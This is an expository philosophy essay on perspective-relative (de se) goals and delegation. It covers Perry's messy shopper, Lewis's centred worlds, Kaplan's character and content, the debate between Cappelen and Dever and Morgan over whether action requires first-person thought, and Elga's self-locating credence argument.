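# Perspective-relative goals and acting on behalf of others

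## What is a perspective-relative goal?

A perspective-relative goal is a goal whose satisfaction depends on who holds it, or on where or when that person is, as well as on what the world is like. Suppose Hana and Omar each want to drink coffee, and Hana drinks the last cup. Only her goal is satisfied, even though both would say "I want coffee" and in a sense want the same thing. Wanting malaria to end is not perspective-relative, because if malaria ends, everyone who wanted it to end has what they wanted.

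The difference matters in practice when one person acts for another. Suppose Hana has an assistant, Rob. Hana is the principal, the person on whose behalf someone acts, and Rob is the delegate, the person who acts. Hana wants coffee. If Rob adopted her goal exactly as she has it, he would want coffee himself and go and drink some. To serve her well, he might instead want Hana to have coffee, whether or not he still works for her. Or he might want whoever he works for to have coffee, in which case he would get it for someone else once he changed jobs. These last two goals are easy to confuse because on most mornings both would lead Rob to get coffee for Hana.

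Philosophers developed most of the vocabulary for such cases while thinking about belief. The two central papers, Perry's *The Problem of the Essential Indexical* (*Noûs*, 1979) and Lewis's *Attitudes De Dicto and De Se* (*Philosophical Review*, 1979), both argue that a complete list of what someone believes about the world can leave out something about that person's mind. Lewis also extends the argument to desire.

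### Indexicals, and three ways of thinking about someone

An indexical is a word or thought whose reference depends on who says or thinks it, or on where or when they do. Kaplan's *Demonstratives* (1977, published in 1989) counts "I", "you", "here", "now", "yesterday" and "actual" among them. Some indexicals, such as "that", refer to nothing in particular until the speaker points or otherwise makes clear what they mean. A speaker who says "I" refers to herself without any such clarification, even if she is pointing at somebody else or believes that she is somebody else.

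Thoughts about people, including beliefs and desires, come in three kinds. A thought is *de dicto* when it is about whoever or whatever fits a description. Rob may believe that the café's oldest customer takes sugar without knowing who that is, and he may want whoever is his employer to have coffee. A thought is *de re* when it is about a particular person or thing, however described. Rob believes of Hana that she is tired, and he wants her to have coffee. One can usually tell the two kinds apart by changing who fits the description. If Hana is Rob's employer and hands the firm over to Omar, Rob's *de dicto* desire can now be satisfied only if Omar has coffee, but his *de re* desire is still about Hana.

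A thought is *de se* when it is about oneself, thought of as oneself. Hana's belief that she is tired and her desire for coffee are both *de se*. Such thoughts differ from *de re* thoughts that happen to concern their owner, because people can think about themselves without realising it. Suppose Hana glances at the café's security screen, sees a shivering woman at the end of the queue and hopes that the woman gets a hot drink soon, without realising that she is the woman. Her hope is *de re* about Hana, but she has not yet formed any hope of getting a hot drink herself.

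The English sentence "Hana hopes that she will get a hot drink" could report either state of mind, whereas "Hana hopes to get a hot drink" reports only the *de se* one. In a series of papers that began in *Ratio* in 1966, Hector-Neri Castañeda studied the pronoun that English speakers use to make the *de se* reading explicit, the "he himself" or "she herself" of "Hana hopes that she herself will get a hot drink". He argued that no name or description can replace it. Lewis gives a reason, using Castañeda's sentence about a magazine editor who knows that he is a millionaire. An editor could know exactly what his world is like, including who its millionaires are, and still not know whether he is one of them.

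### The shopper and the two gods

In his best-known example, Perry describes following a trail of sugar around a tall supermarket counter, looking for the shopper with the torn sack to tell him about the mess. The trail got thicker with every lap. Eventually Perry realised that the torn sack was in his own cart, and he stopped to straighten it.

Perry had believed all along that the shopper with the torn sack was making a mess. He seems to have stopped because he came to believe something he would put as "I am making a mess". He meant the case to show that this explanation fails when any other expression replaces the "I". The belief that John Perry is making a mess explains why he stopped only if he also believes that he is John Perry, which brings back the indexical. Descriptions have the same problem. Even if he thought of himself as the only bearded philosopher in a Safeway west of the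 Mississippi, he would still have to believe that he was that philosopher. He might also be wrong about the beard and the shop, having shaved that morning and gone to the A & P, and he would still be making a mess.

Saying that Perry had a *de re* belief about the right man does not help either. He imagines mirrors at the ends of the counter, so that he sees his own reflection and mistakes it for the culprit on the far side. He now believes of John Perry that he is making a mess, yet he speeds up.

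Times raise the same difficulty. A professor wants to be punctual for a department meeting and knows that it begins at noon. At noon he is sitting motionless in his office, and then he gets up. He had the same desire and belief all along, but he has just come to think that the meeting begins *now*. Perry (2022) reports in *Are There Essential Indexicals?* that Castañeda called "I" and "now" essential indexicals. Perry still maintains that there are some, although other philosophers deny that action depends on thoughts of this kind.

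In the supermarket, Perry lacked some ordinary information, such as whose cart held the torn sack. Lewis constructed a case in which no such information is missing. Two gods live in a world and know every fact about it. One lives on the tallest mountain and throws down manna, and the other lives on the coldest mountain and throws down thunderbolts. Neither knows which of the two he is. (Perhaps, Lewis suggests, they see every part of their world equally well and so cannot tell where they are looking from.) If one of them found out, he would learn something, even though he already knew every fact about the world. Lewis concludes that knowing one's own place in the world does not reduce to knowing which world one is in.

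Lewis argues that a god could know which possible world he lives in and still not know which of the two mountains he is on, because both mountains are in that world. This answers the objection that the gods are missing a fact, namely whether they live in this world or in a second possible world exactly like it except that the gods have changed places.

He then applies the case to desire, and this version bears most directly on goals. Suppose the gods want exactly the world they have, with every fact as it is, and neither minds which god he is. If one of them came to want to be the god with the manna, he would want something more than he did before, yet there is no further fact for him to want. Lewis adds a case about time. On the Wednesday evening when he has finished with graduate admissions, he will sit by the fire and think, in a phrase he takes from Arthur Prior, "Thank goodness that's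 over!" He will be pleased that the chore is now behind him, not that it ends on a particular date, since he knew the date while he was still reading folders and took no comfort from it.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Locating Beliefs* (2022) separates arguments from ignorance, like the story about the gods, from arguments that start from a difference between two people. Ignorance cases tend to become outlandish because nearly everyone has some description that they take to fit only themselves, and a critic can always reply that one more fact, stated in terms of that description, would have removed the ignorance. Arguments from differences between people can use ordinary cases. Suppose A wants to lead and B wants to follow. Both favour the worlds in which A leads and B follows, so they agree entirely about how the world should go, but they still differ in what they want.

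There is also an objection that ignorance of this kind has nothing special to do with "I". Valente (2017), in *What is special about indexical attitudes?*, traces it to Robert Stalnaker in 1981 and illustrates it with Rudolf Lingens, a character of Perry's who has lost his memory and sits in the Stanford library reading a biography of himself. In Valente's variant, Lingens knows that he is Lingens but not that he also goes by the name Joseph K. After some reading, he believes that Joseph K has a published biography and that Lingens has none. Both beliefs are about the same man, and it is as hard to say what distinguishes them as it was in the original story, though no indexical is involved. Valente accepts this much and looks for what is peculiar to indexical thoughts in what it takes for two people to share one. The objection weakens the argument from ignorance, but it does not obviously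 apply to A and B, who may know every name either of them has ever had.

### From worlds to centred worlds

Lewis's own remedy is to change what beliefs and desires are about. He starts from a view he had once held, that their objects are propositions. By a proposition he means a set of possible worlds, where each world is a complete way things might be. For example, the proposition that Hana drinks coffee on Tuesday morning is the set of all worlds in which she does. A proposition cannot distinguish between people who live in the same world, because the world they share is either in the set or not.

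A property can distinguish between inhabitants of the same world. Lewis treats a property as the set of all possible individuals who have it, so the property of drinking coffee includes some inhabitants of a world and excludes others. He proposes that the object of every belief and every desire is a property. To believe something is to ascribe a property to oneself, and to want something is to want to have a property. This covers attitudes toward propositions too, because every proposition has exactly one matching property, that of living in a world where the proposition holds. Someone who wants malaria to end, for example, wants to live in a world where it ends. But a property that only some inhabitants of a world have matches no proposition. On this view, *de dicto* attitudes are therefore a special case of *de se* ones. Roderick Chisholm defended a similar account around the same time,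 and Turner (2009), in *Fitting Attitudes De Dicto and De Se*, calls it the property theory.

The account can handle some odd wishes. Lewis remarks that he might want to be a poached egg, an ordinary one that neither walks nor talks. He thinks there is no possible world in which he is one, so the set of worlds matching his wish would be empty. But what he would want is the property of being a poached egg, which plenty of eggs have.

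The same ideas can be written in terms of centred worlds, which are more convenient for mathematics. A centred world is a possible world with a marked individual and time in it, written (w, i, t). Each property corresponds to the set of centred worlds whose marked individual has that property at the marked time. Lewis credits the idea to W. V. Quine, who considered a cat running from a dog and wanting to get on to a roof. Some possible worlds contain many similar cats, one safe on a roof and another in the dog's jaws, so it is unclear whether the cat wants or fears such a world. Quine suggested marking a point in each world, though he did not adopt this approach in the end. The cat then wants the centred worlds whose marked point lies inside a cat on a roof, and fears those whose marked point lies inside a cat that the dog has caught.

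Goals enter through the utility function, a rule that gives each outcome a number, higher for outcomes the agent prefers. If outcomes are worlds, the function has the form U(w). If they are centred worlds, it has the form U(w, i, t). Lewis thought that decision theory could make this change and otherwise carry on much as before. Hana's wish, at nine o'clock on Tuesday, looks like this in the two forms:

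- World form: U(w) = 1 if Hana drinks coffee soon after nine on Tuesday in w, and 0 otherwise.
- Centred form: U(w, i, t) = 1 if i drinks coffee soon after t in w, and 0 otherwise.

Now take two worlds. In w1 Hana gets the last cup and Omar goes without, and in w2 it is the other way round.

| | w1 | w2 |
|---|---|---|
| World form, written for Hana | 1 | 0 |
| World form, written for Omar | 0 | 1 |
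| Centred form, with i = Hana and t = nine | 1 | 0 |
| Centred form, with i = Omar and t = nine | 0 | 1 |

The two forms give the same numbers, but the centred form uses a single function for both Hana and Omar. The world form needs a different function for each, which makes their goals seem opposed and doesn't show that they have a goal in common. The centred function also still applies when Hana wants another cup at three in the afternoon, whereas her world-form function specifies nine o'clock and has to be replaced.

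The world form also fails to distinguish two different states of mind. A friend might care only that Hana gets her coffee at nine. The friend's U(w) would be identical to Hana's, so we cannot tell from U(w) whether the person who has it wants coffee or wants Hana to have coffee. The centred form distinguishes the two. The friend's function gives w1 the value 1 whichever individual is marked, while Hana's gives it 1 only if the marked individual is the one drinking. The difference would show in Hana's behaviour if she lost her memory, as Lingens did. If she wanted coffee in the usual way, she would reach for the nearest cup. If she had the friend's wish instead, she would first have to find out where Hana was.

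A last loss concerns worlds in which Hana cannot tell which person she is. Suppose a world contains two forgetful women in two similar cafés, only one of whom is about to get a coffee, and everything Hana knows about herself is true of both. Does she want to live in that world? Lewis asks the same kind of question about Lingens, who wants to find his way out of the library, and answers yes and no: Lingens wants to be in such a world as someone who gets out, but not as someone who stays lost. A single number for the whole world cannot represent both preferences.

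For Rob, though, the world form is close to what the job requires, because handing a goal from principal to delegate involves filling in its centre, the person i and the time t. If he adopts the centred function with himself as i, he drinks the coffee. If he fixes i as Hana and t as nine o'clock, the centred function becomes U(w), and he assigns each world the same number she does.

Rob has to do the filling in from his own perspective, and Lewis's account of *de re* thought complicates this. On that account, Rob believes of Hana that she is tired only if he stands in a suitable relation to her and to nobody else, such as being on the telephone to her, and ascribes to himself the property of standing in that relation to someone who is tired. Not every relation is suitable. Anyone can work out that the shortest spy is a spy without thereby having a belief about a particular person. Lewis says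 that other attitudes work in the same way. If he is right, Rob's wish about Hana rests on a wish about his own situation, for instance that the woman on the line should get coffee, together with the fact that the woman on the line is Hana, so if Rob has dialled a wrong number, he will be trying to get coffee for a stranger.

### The rule for "I" and the person it picks out

Lewis described what Hana and Omar have in common by changing the object of the wish. Kaplan's work on language suggests another way to describe it. Kaplan distinguishes two kinds of meaning that an indexical has. Its character is the rule that fixes its reference. The rule for "I" is that it refers to the speaker or writer, and this rule is the same for everyone who speaks English. Its content is what the word contributes on a given occasion, which for "I" is the person it refers to. When Hana and Omar both say "I want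 coffee", their sentences have the same character but different contents.

The rule for "I" applies to the situation in which someone speaks, not to the situations the speaker is talking about. Kaplan's example is "I wish I were not speaking now." The situation in which this is said determines who "I" refers to and what time "now" refers to. The wish is fulfilled in any situation where that person is silent at that time. Such a situation may contain no speaker, in which case applying the rule for "I" within it would pick out no one.

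A person who wants to say the same thing in a new context therefore often has to change the words. Kaplan cites Gottlob Frege's remark that to say tomorrow what one says today using the word "today", one must use the word "yesterday". Rob faces the same problem whenever he speaks for Hana. If he repeats her words, "I want coffee", at the counter, he preserves the character but asks for a coffee of his own. To preserve the content, he has to say "she wants coffee".

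Perry based his answer to the shopper case on an early version of this distinction. He separates the state a believer is in from what the believer thereby believes. All shoppers ready to say "I am making a mess" are in the same belief state, which leads them all to check their carts, but each believes something different because each belief is about a different person. Applied to desire, this means that Hana and Omar are in the same state but want different things. Hana wants Hana to drink coffee, and Omar wants Omar to. On Lewis's account, they want the same thing, the property of drinking coffee, and one may get it without the other. Lewis grants that Perry's scheme works as well as his own and objects only that it is more complicated. The choice matters little for describing goals, because on both accounts Hana's wish includes something that the proposition about Hana leaves out. Lewis's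 version has the practical advantage of fitting directly into a utility function.

According to *Attitudes and Ascriptions in Stalnaker Models*, Stalnaker accepts that one needs centred worlds to describe a believer's state, but holds that what the person believes is an ordinary, uncentred proposition. The view is easy to misread. In *Stalnaker on self-location II*, Schwarz retracts his own earlier attempt and draws mainly on the third chapter of Stalnaker's *Our Knowledge of the Internal World* (2008) and the fifth of his *Context* (2014). Weber's *Indexical Beliefs and Communication* describes Stalnaker's motive as keeping a simple model of communication, and Rob's case shows the appeal. When Hana tells him "I want coffee" and he believes her, he comes to believe that Hana wants coffee, not that he does. It is natural to say that the proposition he comes to believe is exactly what she told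 him. Weber argues that the proposal nevertheless fails to account for beliefs about one's own place in the world.

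## Does acting require thoughts about oneself?

Rob may want only that Hana have coffee, but he has to walk to the counter himself, and it is natural to suppose that he won't go until he thinks something like "I should go". Many philosophers concluded more generally from Perry and Lewis that nobody can act without some *de se* thought, a thought about oneself as oneself. Cappelen and Dever deny this in *The Inessential Indexical* (2013) and again in *Action Without the First Person Perspective* (2017). If they are right, a delegate could do its whole job without any *de se* thoughts.

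### The bear attack

The simplest form of the orthodox argument uses an example that goes back to Perry. Hana and Omar are out walking when a bear attacks Hana. Both believe that a bear is attacking Hana, and both want her to survive. Hana curls up in a ball and Omar runs away. Since they agree about who is in danger and want the same outcome, something else must explain why they act differently. The obvious candidate is that Hana thinks "that is me" and Omar does not.

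Stephan Torre has turned this reasoning into a general argument. Two people whose *de se* beliefs differ will act differently, or at least be disposed to. Only a difference in what they believe can explain this, so *de se* beliefs must have a content that third-person beliefs lack. The claim that all action needs *de se* thought requires the further premise that, for every action, there could be someone like Omar, who shares all the agent's third-person attitudes but does something else.

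### Acting on third-person intentions

Cappelen and Dever argue against the claim that an explanation of an action is *necessarily* incomplete if it leaves out the agent's first-person thoughts. A single possible counterexample would refute this claim, and they offer one. François believes that someone is about to shoot François, wants François to escape, and believes that François will escape if he ducks under the table. He ducks. Cappelen and Dever hold that these beliefs and this desire completely explain his action, while an opponent would insist on adding that he also thinks "I am François".

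To show how an agent could work this way, they proposed the Action Inventory Model. An agent's third-person beliefs and desires produce third-person intentions, which are intentions that some named person do something. The agent also has an inventory of the actions it can perform. It keeps comparing its intentions with the inventory and acts when it notices a match, while an intention without a match idles. The bear attack would then go as follows:

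1. Hana and Omar both believe that Hana will be safest if she curls up and that Omar will be safest if he runs.
2. Both want Hana and Omar to survive, so both intend that Hana curl up and that Omar run.
3. Hana's inventory contains *Hana curls up* but not *Omar runs*. Omar's contains *Omar runs* but not *Hana curls up*.
4. Each of them therefore carries out one of the two intentions, and the other idles.

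They have the same attitudes throughout, and they behave differently because they can do different things. The same explanation applies to the coffee. If Hana and Rob both intend that Rob fetch it, only Rob's inventory contains the action, so he goes.

Cappelen and Dever offered the model as a proof of concept, and they regret that readers took it for a theory of how people actually act. They have since added other models, including one in which a god carries out people's intentions for them. A helpful god sends François under the table as soon as François believes "François is in danger", whereas a less helpful one waits until François also believes "I am François". Both gods are possible, and their argument needs only the helpful one. In another model, an absent-minded chief executive named Jeeve Stobs doesn't know where he or the beer is, but when he says "Beer!" an assistant brings him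 one.

One might object that the assistants have to know where they themselves are. Cappelen and Dever answer that this would not matter, because Stobs would still be acting without first-person thoughts. That is a fair reply about Stobs, but Rob is in the assistant's position. Cappelen and Dever also suggest giving every assistant an assistant, without end, but admit that such regresses are hard to judge. A robot that plots itself on its map as one object among others, and puts a book on a table without any further belief about which object it is, is closer to Rob's case.

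More generally, an agent's success can depend on something it has no thoughts about, which supports all these models. A baseball player catches a high ball by running so that the rate of change of the tangent of the ball's angle of elevation stays constant. He needs no beliefs about tangents, only eyes and legs that respond in the right way. Cappelen and Dever use the term "overrepresentation fallacy" for inferring that an agent must have a thought about something because its success depends on that thing. The cup's position relative to Rob's hand must affect how his hand moves, but it does not follow that Rob must have a belief about where he is.

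### Companies

In *Acting Without Me*, Cappelen and Dever discuss companies, a more familiar kind of agent than gods and infinite staffs. Apple announces a new iPhone because it wants a larger market share and believes that the announcement will help. Cappelen and Dever take this to be an intentional action and argue that we cannot simply infer it from the staff's intentions. If one employee drafts half the announcement, another drafts the rest, a third edits it and a fourth sends it to the newspapers, perhaps no individual announces anything. They also imagine a board whose members all secretly want the price of the iPhone to go up. Each wrongly believes that the others hate him and will vote against whatever he supports, so they all vote for a cut, and Apple lowers the price.

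Cappelen and Dever ask whether Apple has to think of itself in some special first-person (*de se*) way to do this, and they consider four accounts of such thinking. On the first, it means arranging the world around one's own location, but Apple hardly has a location. On the second, it means keeping track of where things are in relation to one's body, but Apple has no body, and what it controls changes all the time. Some philosophers hold that in *de se* thought the thinker has no explicit mental symbol for herself, but it is unclear what would count as an explicit symbol in a company's beliefs. Others tie *de se* thought to inward-looking sources of knowledge such as introspection. Apple may have something similar in its internal accounts, but it could still act on information about its own profits if it had to learn it from the *Wall Street Journal*.

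One could object that companies don't literally act, but Cappelen and Dever answer that every attempt to distinguish company action from real action assumes the point in dispute. It seems more promising to reply that companies have many *de se* states, on an undemanding account of what those are. Cappelen and Dever say their list of accounts is not exhaustive, and it omits one on which a state is *de se* if it is about someone because they are in that state. For example, a line headed "revenue" in Apple's own books need not mention Apple, since it is about Apple's revenue simply because the books are Apple's. The example of companies shows that action does not require a body, a location or introspection, but it leaves open whether action requires *de se* states in this undemanding sense.

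### Two people who could do the same thing

The Action Inventory Model explains differences in behaviour by differences in ability, so its critics have looked for cases in which the abilities are the same. In Torre's case, David's trousers catch fire. He stops, drops and rolls, while Susan, who has seen it happen, runs for the extinguisher. Without her knowing it, Susan's neurons have a wireless connection to David's motor cortex, so she too can bring it about that David stops, drops and rolls. Only David performs this action, although it is in both their inventories and they share all their third-person beliefs and desires.

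Cappelen and Dever accept that this could happen. They think people can do things without believing that they can, so they do not attribute Susan's failure to act to her lack of that belief. An exhausted runner, for example, may be convinced that she cannot finish an ultramarathon, keep running, and finish. They then suppose that David does not believe he can roll either. David and Susan now match in all their attitudes, they say, including *de se* ones, yet only David rolls. The orthodox theory would then leave this difference unexplained, just as theirs does. They suggest that habit explains it. Susan is not used to moving other people's bodies, so it never occurs to her to try.

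Cappelen and Dever also describe a race that both David and Susan could either run or skip, though neither believes that they can do either. David runs and Susan skips, each out of habit. This example makes a good case that attitudes of any kind leave some of what people do unexplained. The reply about the fire is less convincing. David may have no belief about whether he can roll, but he still believes that *his own* trousers are on fire, and Susan believes no such thing about hers. Cappelen and Dever complain that their opponents stipulate away every third-person difference and then keep discovering first-person ones, but this difference was in Torre's story from the start.

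Dilip Ninan objects to the way the model describes actions. Omar cannot perform *Hana curls up*, but he can curl up. If Hana's beliefs and desires explain why she curls up, then anyone else who has them should, other things being equal, curl up too. Cappelen and Dever reply that this depends on how one classifies actions. Nobody expects a person who shares Hana's attitudes to perform "actions performed by Hana", or to do something dangerous whenever she does. They hold instead that people who share beliefs, desires *and* available actions will do the same thing, where the description of the action names the agent.

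Cappelen and Dever add in a footnote that they can recover nearly everything Ninan wants by deleting the agent's name from the attitudes as well as from the action. Hana believes that a bear is attacking Hana, and on another day Omar believes that a bear is attacking Omar. With the names removed, their beliefs have the same form, and so do their actions. But the blank that remains has the same role as the marked individual in a centred world, so both sides need a place for the agent to state the pattern. Lewis puts it in what the agent believes and wants, while Cappelen and Dever put it in how the theorist groups agents.

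### Are all intentions about the person who has them?

Matthew Babb defended the orthodox view in 2016 with a short argument. Acting intentionally requires intentions, and every intention is *de se*, so acting intentionally requires something *de se*. People do say things like "Jill intends Jack to go running", but Babb takes this to be short for "Jill intends to see to it that Jack goes running". Otherwise Jill would literally be making Jack's decisions, which only Jack can do. If Babb is right, the Action Inventory Model fails at its second step. Hana and Rob could not both intend that Rob fetch the coffee, because Hana's intention would really be that *she* get him to do it.

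Morgan (2018), in *Impersonal Intentions*, agrees that nobody can make another person's decisions but denies that this shows intentions must be *de se*, or about oneself as oneself. For example, Jill might intend that the tea be in the cup, which doesn't involve making another person's decisions. Morgan describes two ways an intention might fail to be *de se*.

On the worldly model, the intention contains no reference to the agent. Jill intends that Ayers Rock cease to exist, and she presses a button that launches a missile at it, but she never formed an intention to press the button. Subpersonal processes, those below the level of her conscious thought, selected that means, much as they select which muscles to twitch when she moves her arm. Morgan doubts that people often act this way, since someone who blows up a rock can normally say how she is doing it.

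In the other model, which comes from Ruth Millikan, the intention is about the agent but refers to her by a kind of private name. Millikan's mind contains a symbol for Millikan, @RM, that is directly connected to her behaviour, so when "@RM runs" is among her intentions, she runs. She expresses the symbol in English as "I", but it refers to her as a proper name would. Babb's mind would contain a different symbol, @Babb. On this view Jill never decides for Jack, because @Jill can only refer to Jill.

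Babb also argues from conflicts between intentions. In one example, Jill decides on Monday to phone her mother at four on Thursday. On Wednesday, having forgotten, she agrees to meet her boss at that time. When she notices the conflict, she gives up one of the plans, and Babb holds that this requires her to be aware of herself as herself. Morgan replies that Jill only has to notice the conflict. Even if that takes a thought such as "I intend both of these things", the intentions themselves need not be *de se*. Similarly, someone may notice that she believes both that climate change is real and that it is not, though neither belief is about her.

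Morgan's last point would stand even if all intentions were *de se*. In the supermarket, Perry intends that the messy shopper stop making a mess. On Babb's reading, he intends that *he himself* see to it that the shopper stops. He therefore has a *de se* intention while he is still spilling sugar, and we still have to explain why he stops only when he forms a different one. Morgan thinks a good explanation should also cover cases without any such intention, such as a man in pain who ticks "I am in pain" on a questionnaire but answers "don't know" to "The messy shopper is in pain".

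### The special role of "now"

José Luis Bermúdez offered a different defence in 2017. He argued that an explanation of an action is incomplete if someone could have every attitude it lists and still not act. Someone could have all of François's attitudes, believe he was not François, and stay in his chair.

Cappelen and Dever first reply with a case in which the agent's attitudes are not about himself. Herman believes that his daughter Nora is in danger and that she will be safe if the door is closed, so he closes it. Being confused about whether he is Herman would not stop him. Their second reply is that we assume normal conditions when we explain actions. Alex picks up a glass of water because she is thirsty. She would not do so if she believed that lifting the glass would lead to the torture of everyone on Earth, but nobody concludes that we have to mention torture to explain drinking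 completely.

Morgan, in *Temporal indexicals are essential*, accepts that Bermúdez has not shown that action requires "I", but claims that the same argument succeeds for "now". Suppose Rob wants to leave for the café at noon, but when noon comes he believes it is still eleven. Like Perry's professor, he will stay where he is. Sceptics about "I" could appeal to Millikan's private names or to worldly desires, but Morgan argues that neither reply works for "now".

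Private names work because the same symbol can recur, so Millikan can have a stable disposition to run when "@RM runs" occurs. If "now" expresses a repeatable symbol, that symbol refers to noon at noon and to eight o'clock at eight, which makes it an indexical. If it expresses a new symbol at every moment, no such symbol lasts long enough to have a stable connection to behaviour. It would also be unclear how each symbol came to refer to the moment at which it occurs, unless it did so *because* it occurs then, which would make it an indexical.

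The counterpart of a worldly desire would be a desire that does not mention the time of acting. Wanting at three to attend a meeting at four does not make anyone get up at three. Someone might want to attend a meeting at some time, but a particular time still has to be chosen, and Morgan doubts that subpersonal processes could choose it. They can learn which movements close a door because people close doors repeatedly, but three o'clock on a given date comes only once. He attributes this contrast between times and agents to the fact that an agent exists at many times and has to act at one of them, whereas it does not exist across many agents and so does not have to choose one to act through.

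Morgan adopts Bermúdez's standard of completeness unchanged, so a sceptic could again object that explanations assume normal conditions, and that a normal agent knows what time it is. The objection is weaker here, because people lose track of the time every day but rarely forget who they are. The sceptic might do better to add times to the inventory, so that *Rob leaves at noon* becomes available only at noon. But something in Rob would still have to respond when it became available, and the signal that started his legs moving would amount to "go now", since it would concern noon only because it occurred at noon.

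### Succeeding by accident

Morgan (2018), in *Accidentally about me*, reaches a much stronger conclusion about "I", arguing that whenever people do something intentionally, they have a *de se* intention to do it. He begins with knowledge, noting that someone who reads the correct time from a stopped clock does not know what time it is, because her belief is true only by accident. He points out that the accident can also lie in *whom* a belief is about. In an example by Richard Heck, the writer Eric Blair loses his memory and goes into hospital, where his doctor, Tony, happens to choose "George Orwell" as a name for him. A friend who has never heard of the patient tells her that George Orwell wrote *1984*, and she concludes that her patient wrote it. Her belief is true, but it is not knowledge, because it is only a coincidence that her patient is the person her friend was talking about.

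Intentions can succeed by accident in a similar way. Suppose Ruth has forgotten who she is and deliberately steps backward, and suppose her intention is about her under a description that happens to fit her, such as "Dever's favourite author". The intention would move her body, so Dever's favourite author would step backward as intended. But if Dever had come to prefer the historian Eric Hobsbawm, the same intention would still have moved Ruth's body, while its success would have required Hobsbawm to move. Morgan concludes that the intention was satisfied too accidentally for the step to count as intentional. Ruth's intentions move Ruth's body because they are hers. For their success to be no accident, they must also be *about* her because they are hers, which is how philosophers generally think *de se* thoughts refer.

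This gives him an answer to Millikan. If @RM refers to Millikan because it is hers, and Babb's symbol refers to Babb because it is his, then one rule covers both symbols. They are better described as one kind of symbol that refers to different people, which is an indexical.

Worldly intentions need a separate reply, because an intention that does not mention the agent cannot be about the wrong person. Ofra Magidor describes someone who gives money to Oxfam because she believes that people are starving and that donations help. Neither belief is about herself, and she might reach into her pocket without a separate thought about doing so, just as her shoulder blade moves when she raises her hand. Morgan replies that even moving the shoulder blade requires a motor command to the muscles. If giving the money worked the same way, it would require a command for Ofra to give it, and the argument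 about accidents would show that this command is about her because it is hers. He also doubts the comparison, because people often cannot say how they raised a hand, while someone who has just given money to Oxfam can say that she gave it.

Morgan's three papers fit together better than their conclusions suggest. Against Babb, he argues only that Babb's arguments fail to show that all intentions are *de se*, and he leaves open whether they are. Against Bermúdez, he argues only that Bermúdez has not ruled out the sceptics' alternatives. In the argument from accidents, he allows for worldly intentions but holds that they lead to action only through a *de se* one. Some tension remains between the paper on "now" and the paper on accidents. In the first, Morgan treats it as a real possibility that Herman's wish for Nora's safety could lead him to close the door without his forming any desire to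 close it. In the second, he rules out the corresponding account of the donation, largely because donors can say what they did. This is good evidence about people, but it does not obviously apply to every possible agent. His point about motor commands applies more widely, but a motor command that concerns a body because it comes from that body's own nervous system is hardly a thought about oneself.

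### What Rob needs

Suppose Rob has the intention that Rob fetch the coffee. For him to act on it, the intention has to move his legs rather than somebody else's. Everyone in the dispute accepts that something must link the intention to Rob's own body. Cappelen and Dever think abilities and habits provide this link, while Morgan thinks it comes from intentions and commands that refer to whoever has them. If the link works, Rob will fetch the coffee whether or not he also believes "I am Rob". He will need a signal to start, but an alarm set for nine would do, even if that signal counts as an indexical on Morgan's view.

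A thought about himself becomes useful to Rob when the link between his name and his movements might fail. Suppose the two assistants in Hana's office swap names. If the old Rob still walks in response to anything that mentions "Rob", he will go to the counter when Hana has sent his colleague. He could correct the mistake if he were able to think "I am not Rob any more", or anything else that distinguished him from whoever has the name. Cappelen and Dever can set such mix-ups aside because they need only one case in which nobody is confused, but someone choosing or building a delegate has to consider how often mix-ups will occur.

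None of this requires Rob to appear in the goal itself. Herman wanted Nora to be safe, and his desire was not about himself. Rob can likewise want Hana to have coffee, and any reference to himself can be limited to how he gets it to her.

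## How does decision theory handle goals that depend on who or where one is?

Hana's own goal does refer to her. She can normally pursue it easily because she knows who and where she is, but decision theory also has to cover cases where she doesn't.

In the standard theory of choice under uncertainty, an agent spreads her credence, or degree of belief, over the possible worlds she might be living in. To rate an act, she multiplies her credence in each world by the utility of what the act would lead to there, and adds up the results. To cover goals about oneself, one replaces worlds with centred worlds throughout. The expected utility of an act a becomes

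EU(a) = Σ Cr(w, i, t) × U(w_a, i, t)

The sum runs over every combination of world w, person i and time t that the agent might occupy. Cr(w, i, t) is her credence that she occupies it, and w_a is the way w would go if she did a.

In a variant of the earlier example, the two forgetful women are in similar cafés, but only one café has a working coffee machine. Each woman can call out an order, and she values a coffee at 1 and the embarrassment of calling out at −0.2. If she gives a credence of 1/2 to being in each café, calling out is worth 1/2 × (1 − 0.2) + 1/2 × (−0.2) = 0.3, so she should do it. Like Lewis's two gods, she could know every fact about her world and still need these credences.

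### Dr Evil and his duplicate

An even split seems natural for the two women. Elga (2004), in *Defeating Dr. Evil with self-locating belief*, defends it in a case with higher stakes. Dr Evil is in an impregnable battlestation on the moon, about to destroy the Earth, when he receives a message from the Philosophy Defense Force, which he knows never misleads anyone. The Force writes that it has created a duplicate of him in a replica of his station, and that the duplicate's experiences match his at every moment, so both are now reading the message. If the duplicate surrenders within ten minutes, the Force will treat him well. Otherwise it will torture him.

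Dr Evil does not care what happens to his duplicates. Before the message came, he might have planned to ignore any such threat, because only a duplicate would be tortured. Now he cannot tell whether he is a duplicate himself. Let V be the value to him of carrying out his plan, T how bad the torture would be for him, and p his credence that he is the real Dr Evil. If surrendering has a value of 0 whether or not he is a duplicate, the expected value of holding out is pV − (1 − p)T. When p is 1/2, he should surrender if T is greater than V, and Elga assumes that it is.

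The threat works because Dr Evil's goal is about himself. A fanatic who wanted only to destroy the Earth, and did not mind who suffered, would hold out however likely he thought it was that he was the duplicate. Surrendering would ruin the plan if he were the original and achieve nothing if he were the duplicate.

Elga's general principle is that two centred worlds deserve equal credence if they belong to the same possible world and the people marked in them cannot tell their situations apart. The principle does not require anyone to give equal credence to being a brain in a vat in a different possible world, however similar that would feel.

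To argue for the principle, Elga imagines that Al goes to sleep knowing that researchers will toss a coin with a 10% chance of heads and will duplicate him however it lands. When Al wakes, he could be himself or the duplicate, and the coin could have landed either way. Elga makes three claims about his credence in heads:

1. It should be 10%, because Al has learned nothing about the coin.
2. It should stay at 10% if he learns that he is Al, because the duplication happens either way.
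3. It should also be 10% if he learns only that *either* the coin landed heads and he is Al *or* it landed tails and he is the duplicate.

By the last two claims, "heads and Al" is a ninth as likely as "tails and Al" and a ninth as likely as "tails and duplicate". The two tails possibilities must therefore have the same credence, 45% each. "Heads and Al" then gets 5%, which leaves 5% for "heads and duplicate". So Al should be exactly 50% confident that he is Al.

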